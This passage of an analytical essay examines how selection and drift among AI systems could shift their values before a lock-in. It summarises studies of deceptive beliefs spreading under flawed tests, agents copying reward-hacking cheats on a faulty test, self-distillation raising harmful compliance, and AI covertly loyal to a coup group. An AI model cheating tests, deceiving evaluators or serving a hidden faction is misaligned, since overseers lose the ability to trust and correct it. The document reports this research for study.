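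An expanding edge doesn't always speed up. Toads also spread south from Queensland, but that front advances less than 10 km a year, and its toads don't travel unusually far. Cold nights seem to hold them back. Toads have also stayed sedentary in Hawai'i, where suitable land is patchy and limited. According to *Living on the Edge*, a review of such invasions by Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues (2026), a front can advance rapidly, stall, or die out when harmful variants and small numbers outweigh the benefits of sorting. Fast travel also harms the toads at the front. They often suffer from spinal arthritis, and Haubrock and colleagues report that they have fewer offspring.

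Shine and colleagues point out that all cane toads can travel quickly, but in most places only some do, and only some of the time. At the tropical front, they all do whenever conditions allow. So evolution turned an occasional behaviour into a permanent one. A long race could likewise make expansion permanent in AI systems that plan to stop later.

### What applies to copied software

In the beetles and plants, and probably to a large extent in the toads, the population at the edge changed because some existing types got there first. The same could happen with AI systems. If several companies or countries launched different designs, this sorting could begin with the first hop.

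Gene surfing doesn't require copying errors either. If a few probes happen to found all the leading colonies, their values will become common at the edge, even if those values have no effect on speed. Error correction can stop new harmful variants from appearing, but the pioneers may still be an unrepresentative sample. Launching many probes of each type would reduce this risk, as would waiting for slower probes before dividing up territory.

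Clonal inheritance also means that selection acts on all of a strain's traits together. In the plant experiment, height, seed weight and competitive ability all rose or fell with the strain. An AI system's values could similarly spread because the system had a good engine. If the fastest early probes belonged to a group that cared about people, concern for people would spread with them. Mating would gradually separate two such traits in a sexual species, but AI developers could separate them at once by copying a rival's engine without its goals.

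The ability to do such copying, on which the strategy-stealing assumption relies, is the biggest difference between AI systems and the organisms in these studies. A slow beetle can't copy a fast one's gait, and bacteria can't use engineering to remove the trade-off between swimming and growth. AI systems might be able to copy faster rivals and engineer away some trade-offs, but physical ones, such as launching early versus launching more seeds, would remain.

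The controls in the plant experiment are the closest parallel to AI systems that reload their original goals at every stop. They fell far behind in the rows with wide gaps, but this is weak evidence that preserving the original type is a serious handicap, because each generation of controls was a random mixture of all 14 strains, including the slow ones. A civilisation could test 14 designs at home, choose the fastest, give it the goals it wanted and copy it exactly from then on. It would fall behind only if its rivals discovered improvements along the way that it couldn't adopt without changing those goals.

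## Experiments on selection among AI models

Researchers can copy, retrain and instruct language models, so experiments on them are closer to the case in dispute than experiments on beetles and plants. What the results imply depends on whether a judge does the selecting. In some experiments a judge picks the answers or models it prefers, as the Illinois breeders picked their corn, while in others agents disappear when they run out of money or fail to reproduce. The futility argument is about survival and growth, so rapid change under a judge supports that argument less than it might seem to. Behaviour has also changed quickly in experiments without selection.

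### A judge that picks the training data

In 2026 a researcher trained versions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, and then trained them further on answers selected by a judge. In each round the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. The judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it ranked highest, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts. For the models trained to prefer gambles, the measure was the share of answers in which the model took the risky bet. For those trained to write insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure their answers were to three questions about their own coding habits.

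Two numbers predict most of what happens. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product estimates the selection differential in the breeder's equation:

average of kept answers − average of all candidates ≈ spread × agreement

The formula multiplies spread by agreement, so with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should be about 0.2 riskier than the average candidate. It needs no extra constant, probably because the best two of six normally distributed candidates average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variance in the actual differences in risk between the kept answers and the average candidate.

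After training, the model roughly matched the average of the kept answers, so heritability was close to 1. Using that average to forecast the next measurement gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The improvement was only moderate because a typical round moved the value little and the measurements were noisy. The improvement was much larger over whole runs, where forecasts of the final value from first-round measurements alone had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

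Most of the movement came early. The average distance a run had moved from its starting value, which equals the error from assuming no change, was 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four. One likely reason is that selection removes the variation it acts on. The standard deviation of a model's answers is 0.5 when half of them take the gamble but only 0.22 when 95% do, which leaves the judge much less to choose between. In one run where the candidates had become nearly uniform, adding answers from the original model got the stuck value moving again. In another run, which had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale, a new judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the trend. The researcher tried each of these changes only once.

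Chance also affected the results. With random errors of realistic size added, the model's 80% prediction bands contained 89% of the final values. But in one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, some values went up and others went down. The judge's agreement depends on the answers it sees, and training keeps changing those answers, so a first-round measurement can't always predict even the direction of change.

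This is extremely strong selection. If the share of risky answers rises from 50% to 81% in one round, their odds increase by a factor of 4.3, a selective advantage (*s*) of about 330%. With a 1% advantage, the same change would take about 146 generations.

However, the selection here is among answers, not AI systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls training within one model "development" and uses "selection" only for what happens among whole models that developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon. If a company repeatedly retrained its model this way and replaced the old version, a few generations could be enough to change a value. But the value would move towards whatever the judge preferred, and a judge that favoured the original values could equally keep them in place. The evidence is also limited to short runs on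 two small model families, and the traits studied, a taste for gambling and a model's description of its own coding, are very different from an ultimate aim.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

A judge can select only for traits it can observe. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this problem in a simulation without language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment score (how good it looks on a test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). A deceptive belief has a positive score and a negative true value. Models whose beliefs score well leave more copies, and true value has no effect of its own on reproduction.

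The correlation between score and true value, ρ, plays the same role as the judge's agreement. If both quantities are normally distributed around zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the share of beliefs that were deceptive, meaning they scored well on the test but did harm, was 25% when the correlation between score and true value (ρ) was 0, about 10% when it was 0.8, and zero when it was 1. At ρ = 0, selection raised the deceptive share to about 35%, because beliefs that scored well spread whether they did good or harm. Even at ρ = 0.8, the amount of deception that became permanent varied from run to run.

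Eicher also varied the strength of selection, β. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves e<sup>0.1β</sup> times as many copies, which is about 10% more when β is 1 and 4.5 times as many when β is 15. With exact copying, stronger selection made the population settle sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength. Once one type has taken over a population of exact copies, further generations change nothing, so the starting mix and the quality of the test matter more than the number of generations.

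Mutation removes this limit. In a version where offspring could swap some of their beliefs for random new ones, the average score under the strongest selection was 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But true value was slightly negative under weak selection and a little lower under strong selection.

This version drew beliefs from three clusters: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. The beneficial and deceptive clusters scored equally well on average. In a related experiment without mutation, 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher finds this rise troubling, but part of it may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted. The final figure includes every belief with a positive score and a negative true value, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster would have met that definition at the start.

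One countermeasure, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, did not help on its own, and average true value fell by 0.06. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to recognise true value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores also fell, which could make the method unattractive to developers. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.12 with no significant loss in scores. Mutation presumably helps by supplying new beliefs for the better test to reward. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

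### Selection by bankruptcy

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, replaced the judge with a market. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Nobody told the agents about the money. Bankrupt agents were removed, and a language model wrote prompts for their replacements by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

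Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which two random agents disappeared each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts. These are the averages over ten runs of 25 rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Times the population was replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.9 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 2.5 |
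| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2.5 |

The last column shows the total number of new agents as a share of the population, which is how Yudkowsky counts generations. By that count, selection transformed both markets in one to three generations.

In the random control, accuracy rose by 29 points with no selection, though with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, rewriting prompts tends to make them more careful, which could account for up to half of the improvement in the market with fines. This effect can't explain the collapse in the market with token charges, because that went in the opposite direction.

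The markets were also harsh. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In the market with fines, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the average agent began at 37%. If tokens had cost a tenth as much, the average agent would have made a profit from the start, few agents would have gone bankrupt, and selection would have been far weaker. The experiment shows that selection through survival can act within a generation or two when most of the population is failing, but it gives no estimate of *s* for a rich AI economy in which systems that care about people still grow.

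The more worrying result for alignment is that accuracy collapsed although the market didn't penalise it. Accuracy and the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Charging for tokens favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", so the agents stopped writing out their working and became inaccurate. Concern for people could disappear in a similar way if it usually accompanied something that selection penalised, such as checking plans for side effects. However, selection changed only the prompts, not the underlying model, so the same model would be accurate again with a different prompt.

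Reversing such a change can take time if few of the old types remain. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Lo and Zhao find a similar delay for aligned systems in their model of coevolution. Better-targeted human help can make selection favour aligned systems again, but they then have to recover from a smaller share, which can take longer if the decline has lasted longer.

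An older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), selected agents by their success in a game. Agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. The best-performing half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, under the same rules, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. But the agents knew that the best performers would survive, so they could also adapt by planning. Without a neutral control, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from selection.

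### Language models that build their own offspring

In those experiments, outside software created the new agents. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny models that reproduce. Each model writes out its genome, a string of text that runs as a program to build a new model and train it to write the same string. Copying errors act as mutations. A hundred models competed with equal computing budgets, and those that needed less compute for training could produce more offspring. The first model was deliberately made to copy poorly.

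Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations caused nearly all of the increase. The ancestor left 2 exact copies, a carrier of the first mutation left 12, and a carrier of both left 21. The takeover formula roughly matches the observed speed. It predicts that a type with a sixfold advantage, like the first mutation's, grows from 1% of the population to half in under three generations, and that a type with a 75% advantage, like the second's, takes about eight.

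Selection was much less effective when the models copied and mutated their own weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Hintze rewarded these models for catching falling blocks in a simple game. In up to 5,000 generations, their average success rate rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%, because most mutations that had any effect broke the models' ability to reproduce. How far selection gets therefore depends on how often mutations are useful or fatal, as well as on the number of generations.

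Twelve of these populations stopped evolving. In each, mutations in the weights disabled the line of code that produced further mutations. Models with this change spread because none of their offspring were defective. Competition can thus favour the exact copying that lock-in relies on, even if nobody intends it.

Knowledge that did not affect reproduction gradually decayed. One lineage carried 100 such facts, and after 300 generations it could answer questions about only 84 of them. A value that neither helps nor harms growth could erode in the same way if copying is inexact.

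Full-sized models can avoid this by copying their files. Training a new model from scratch on the original's output is far less faithful. Hintze did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial-style model, using 2 billion tokens of output, which takes about two days on a powerful rented chip. The copy reproduced its genome almost perfectly but kept only about a third of the original's lead over random guessing on standard tests.

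### Inheritance with no selection

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how well a preference survives when nobody selects for it. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, so no words about owls remained, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on the result. That copy produced numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. Its immediate successors did so 56% of the time, and the tenth generation 21%.

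After the first step, the preference faded by about 10% per generation. A value that faded at this rate would need to give its holders a growth advantage of about 11% just to keep its share, so the transmission term in the Price equation would far outweigh a selective advantage of 1%. But the experiment deliberately used sequences of numbers, which are a poor way to pass on a value, and developers who wanted their models' values to last would use a better one. On the other hand, the owl preference may usually fade faster than this, since Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages for the unusually large share of the first model's output that passed the filter.

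A trait can also persist without showing in a model's behaviour. When the experimenters removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. When they shifted the original model's activity in the direction that a tenth-generation model's had moved, it mentioned owls even without the prompt. A survey of behaviour could therefore miss some of the variation that selection might later act on.

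Vo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues on seven other traits. Most faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training, and in the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

Safety training doesn't always last. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own answers while giving them harmless extra feedback. The models answered safely or refused at first, but in the worst cases their compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from around 30% to more than 90%, even though no judge favoured the harmful answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the feedback slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round of training amplifies the shift. Larger models changed more than smaller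 ones. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't have this effect, so it isn't inevitable when a model learns from itself.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight open models on a shared pool of their own text for five generations. All eight drifted towards a style with fewer function words such as "the" and "of". When one model wrote 90% of the pool, the others drifted in the same direction but lagged by about two and a half generations, and they came no closer to that model's style than when all eight contributed equally. This is evidence only about style, but if the result also holds for values, a company that supplied most of the world's training data might delay drift without making other systems share its aims.

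### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can spread among AI agents even when no model is being trained. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using released models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test.

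In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents working in teams, who could read their teammates' earlier submissions, 4% cheated if they had seen only honest work, but 94% did after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

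Vaid also placed a single persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The odds of cheating grew by about 50% per round, the same rate as for a type with an *s* of 50%, even though no replication generation had passed. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

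The change happened quickly but didn't last. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These agents picked up a strategy from their surroundings, but their weights, where any lasting values would be, hadn't changed. That fits the view that AI systems can copy one another's strategies much faster than selection can change their values. It also means that a sudden outbreak of selfish behaviour wouldn't by itself be evidence that selfish systems had multiplied faster than the others. The behaviour could become lasting if developers trained new models on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether that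 would happen.

### Feedback that narrows people's beliefs

The beliefs of people who use AI could also converge without competition between systems. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People then treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They tell the AI their new beliefs, and the process repeats.

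The group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Here a trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the group eventually finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows, so the threshold may be harder to cross in a large population than it looks.

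They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people started with varied opinions on four contentious topics and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see what all of them believed. Within 200 rounds, opinion on every topic had gathered near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new evidence from the world that could have countered this shift. A round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time.

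For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over about a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, they estimated a loss of diversity after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

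If this feedback is real, it could work on the timescale of product releases, much faster than selection with a small advantage. It would also reduce variety among the people who decide what AI systems should value, so it could contribute to an unintended lock-in. But the conversations show changes in what people wrote about, which may reflect new uses for chatbots as much as new convictions, and a year of data can't establish that a loss of diversity is permanent.

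## How soon lock-in could come, and how much selection fits before it

Nobody can measure how long selection will have before lock-in, but forecasters and AI companies have published dates for some of the steps that would probably come first.

### How short-term power could become permanent

A government can begin a lock-in before it is able to secure its power permanently. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to make a further twenty likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it is probably already possible to reach. The point of no return might therefore come before anyone has the technology to make a constitution permanent. The framers of the US Constitution may even have reached escape velocity by accident. Their liberal values have lasted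 for more than 250 years in modified form, and would last far longer if the United States built the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and AI-enforced institutions then upheld those values.

Even if each term in power is longer than the last, the argument depends on the risk of losing power falling from stage to stage. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, however long it lasts. They need 17 stages to reach a million years, and their chance of surviving them all is 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about 17%. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill expects the risk to fall because AI advisers would prevent many mistakes and because new inventions would eventually stop upsetting the existing order.

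Leaders might also stay securely in power while the values of the AI systems under them change. Suppose they hold power for the first 70 years but let those systems copy themselves freely, with a new generation every month. That is 840 generations, enough for a type with a 1% advantage to go from 1% of the population to about 98%.

MacAskill also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures uncertainty. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its variance falls by a third when the odds shift to 79:21 in either direction. The expected variance also falls by a third if this century has a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged. The estimate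 is therefore compatible with very different probabilities of a full lock-in. MacAskill bases it on his own judgement rather than a model.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of creating an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI says it has already created an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced both goals in October 2025, with a September 2026 target for the intern. OpenAI met that target by its own measurements.

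Some outside forecasters expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say AI has reached the level of a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in their group, the AI Futures Project, now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before November, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

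The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI has solved many well-defined mathematical problems without inventing new fields of mathematics, and he thinks AI research depends even more than mathematics does on solving such problems.

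Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He reports in his introduction that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI very quickly with a fixed supply of chips.

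The evidence for fast progress is incomplete. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, saying the data could help competitors. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performs much worse on real work than on tests. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied.

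These are all dates for capable AI, and lock-in could come much later. The Forethought paper on lock-in allows for extra time after AGI to develop systems with the right stabilising features, and somebody would still have to decide to use them. How much selection fits before lock-in depends mostly on the length of this gap. If lock-in comes ten years after transformative AI, selection among such systems has ten years whether they arrive in 2028 or 2040. A later arrival would give selection more time to act on today's less capable models, but people supervise those much more closely.

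### What counts as an AI generation

A company can start another copy of a model very quickly, but one new copy among millions isn't a replication generation. Figures in 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, allow a rough estimate of how quickly copies multiply. Before June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research department ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day. Agent labour per human therefore more than tripled in about eleven weeks, so it doubled at least once every seven weeks.

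This measures growth, not selection. Researchers started new agents because they had work for them, and copies of a single model have no differences for selection to act on.

A fine-tune, which is a model given extra training, can be ready in days. It starts a new generation only when its owner replaces most of the old copies with it. Some companies might do this every week, but that is an assumption.

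The time between major releases is easier to establish. GPT-6 Astra came out a few days before 7 September 2026, according to the same Chinese report. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist, dates OpenAI's system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for its successor, Astra 6.2, to 17 November. The interval is about eleven weeks, just below Lo and Zhao's range of three months to a year. Google is releasing models faster, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, or about one every twelve days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These may come from the same development effort, in which case they make up one generation.

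In space, generations could be far longer, such as the 100 years of the colonists in the earlier example.

| Generation | Length | Number in ten years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes replace the old versions | 1 week | 520 | Assumed |
| Running copies double | 7 weeks or less | 75 or more | Estimated from one company's growth over one summer |
| Company releases a new model | 11 weeks | 47 | Measured from two OpenAI releases |
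| Colony founds another colony | 100 years | 0 | Assumed |

At its current pace, OpenAI would release only six or seven more models before March 2028. AI could speed up releases, but it would probably also bring the automated researcher forward. If both happened twice as fast, there would be the same number of generations in half the time.

A deliberate slowdown could change how much selection fits before lock-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Amodei calls on Congress to set a speed limit that stops AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait.

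Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added these waits to the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Four months is less than two of OpenAI's current release intervals. Even if one type of AI gained 10% on the others with each release, two more releases would multiply its odds by only 1.21. The 60-day wait would therefore give people some time to test new models without allowing much more selection.

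### The advantage a type needs in ten years

Suppose lock-in comes ten years after transformative AI. The takeover formula then gives the smallest advantage per generation that would bring a type to half the population in time:

| Length of a generation | Starting at one in a million | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300% | 58% | 25% |
| 11 weeks | 34% | 10% | 4.8% |
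| 1 month | 12% | 3.9% | 1.85% |
| 1 week | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

For small advantages, halving the time until lock-in roughly doubles the advantage a type needs. With monthly generations and lock-in after five years, a type that starts with a 10% share needs an advantage of about 3.7%.

Only the eleven-week interval in this table comes from dated events. The ten years are an assumption, as are the starting share of expansionist AI systems and the size of their advantage, which nobody has measured. The experiments on language models produced some very large advantages, but the experimenters had designed the judges and markets to select strongly.

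The table can also mislead, because the advantage may depend on the length of a generation. In the earlier example, hoarders gained 2.6% per generation on givers who gave away 5% of their income. With weekly generations, that is nearly enough for a type that starts at one in a million to take over in ten years. But that figure is for capital that doubles every generation. Doubling weekly for ten years would take 520 doublings, far more than the matter in the visible universe would allow. If capital grows more slowly, the hoarders gain less each week.

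For an advantage that comes from reinvesting more, total growth matters and the length of a generation doesn't. If hoarders reinvest everything and their capital grows steadily by a factor of *G* before lock-in, the ratio of their capital to the givers' grows by a factor of

*G*<sup>0.05</sup>

when the givers give away 5% of their income. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, notes that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If capital grew a billionfold too, the ratio would grow by a factor of 2.8. Hoarders who started with 10% of all capital would end up with 24%, and hoarders who started with 1% would have 2.8%. If the givers gave away half their income, the ratio would grow by a factor of nearly 32,000, and hoarders who started with 1% would own 99.7%.

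Short generations do speed up selection when the advantage comes from replacement. If operators decide every week which program to run on their chips, and choose one type 1% more often than its share would predict, that type gains 1% a week even if the number of chips doesn't grow. The weekly row of the table applies to cases like this. Naam's evidence that AI handles real work less well than tests suggest may be a reason to expect operators to keep making such choices themselves for some time.

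### A constant yearly chance of lock-in

Lock-in might not come on a fixed date. If it has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that selection has *T* years to work is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With monthly generations, these are the chances that a type reaches half the population before lock-in:

| Starting share and advantage | Years needed | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
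| One in a million, 1% | 116 | 31% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| One in a million, 10% | 12 | 89% | 54% | 7% |
| 10%, 1% | 18 | 83% | 39% | 2% |
| 10%, 10% | 2 | 98% | 91% | 65% |

Selection may well finish before lock-in happens, even though a constant yearly chance of lock-in makes it certain eventually. If that chance is 5% a year, the two are about equally likely to come first for a rare type with a large advantage or a common type with a small one.

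Assuming a constant chance is convenient but probably inaccurate. The chance could rise as the technology for enforcing a constitution improved. It could also fall, for example if settlers spread too far for anyone to control them. If the yearly chance started at 10% and halved every year, the total chance of lock-in would never exceed 19%.

### Values fixed partway through a takeover

Selection can affect the long-run future even if the values it favors don't reach half the population, because lock-in fixes whatever values are powerful at the time. Suppose expansionists start with 10% of the population, generations last a month and lock-in comes after ten years. With a 1% advantage per generation they will have 27% by then, and with a 2% advantage they will have 54%.

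If the lock-in lets every group keep its share of resources, the difference between these advantages moves about a quarter of the resources to the expansionists. If a majority writes the constitution for everyone, the same difference gives the expansionists everything. Someone who feared selection would therefore prefer a proportional lock-in, unless they were sure of getting the majority. But a proportional lock-in would also permanently guarantee the expansionists their 27%.

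### One dominant power

MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, to put one country or alliance far ahead of the others. If growth keeps accelerating, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in output. While output doubles once a year, a country six months ahead produces 1.4 times as much as its rival. Once output has doubled every month for six months, the same lead means it produces 64 times as much. The leading country might then claim unowned resources in the solar system and outgrow everyone else without fighting. MacAskill also cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that a small group could seize power within a country using AI systems secretly loyal to it. Such a coup could fix the group's values within days.

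Selection has the least time if one developer wins a decisive lead. If that happens after ten releases, an AI type that gains 10% per release will have grown from 1% of the population to only 2.6%. The developer can then choose which AI systems to keep, so their earlier shares may hardly matter.

But the race determines whose values are locked in. If safety checks make each of a developer's releases take 10% longer, after ten releases it is a full release behind, which is currently eleven weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A careful developer could therefore lose its lead through a 10% handicap that would barely change the mix in a large population.

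This selection acts on a handful of companies or countries, so luck could easily outweigh it. One developer may win because it has a better idea or more chips. The direction of selection is still a concern because, even if all the developers shared the same aims, the least careful would have the best chance of winning.

### Several powers with competing AI lines

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several long-lived AI institutions had conflicting values. The reader expected natural selection to continue among them, which would leave the future as open as the evolution of life on Earth.

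That seems right if the institutions can't agree on a treaty or defend their territory, but the speed of selection depends on which differences remain. If each power had already fixed the values of all its own AI systems, selection could act only on differences in growth between the powers. A power that started with 10% of the world's resources and grew 1% faster per year than the rest would need about 220 years to own half. If each power instead let many AI types compete within its borders and replaced them monthly, a type with a 1% advantage per generation would grow from 10% to half in about 18 years.

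Efforts to make AI safe could extend this period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. MacAskill sees some hope for it, since leaders in both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and each country could probably detect the other's cheating.

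The agreement's effect on selection would depend on what it slowed. A ban on training new models would leave companies free to copy some existing models more than others. Limits on new chips and power stations, which MacAskill suggests, would slow growth, but operators could still replace one program with another on the chips they had. Ten extra years of monthly replacement would add 120 generations. To limit selection during a slowdown, governments would have to restrict replacement as well, or keep choosing AI systems partly for their values.

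MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, so that an early mistake doesn't become permanent. The term could be 20 years, for example, or a certain amount of computation. With monthly generations, 20 years is long enough for a type with a 1% advantage to grow from 10% of the population to 55%. If AI systems had a say in the renewal, most of those taking part would then be of a type that was a minority when the law passed. A limit based on computation would arrive sooner if AI systems multiplied quickly, so it is the better choice for anyone worried about selection.

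### Uncoordinated space settlement

MacAskill thinks space settlement could become possible soon after an intelligence explosion, since launching probes would take little of the sun's energy. If many independent groups left in different directions, they might lock in their lack of coordination, but their values could still change.

No colony would found another within the first ten years, because the nearest other star system is about four light years away and the first settlers would have to build an economy there first. Any selection in that time would happen before departure and would affect which values the settlers took with them.

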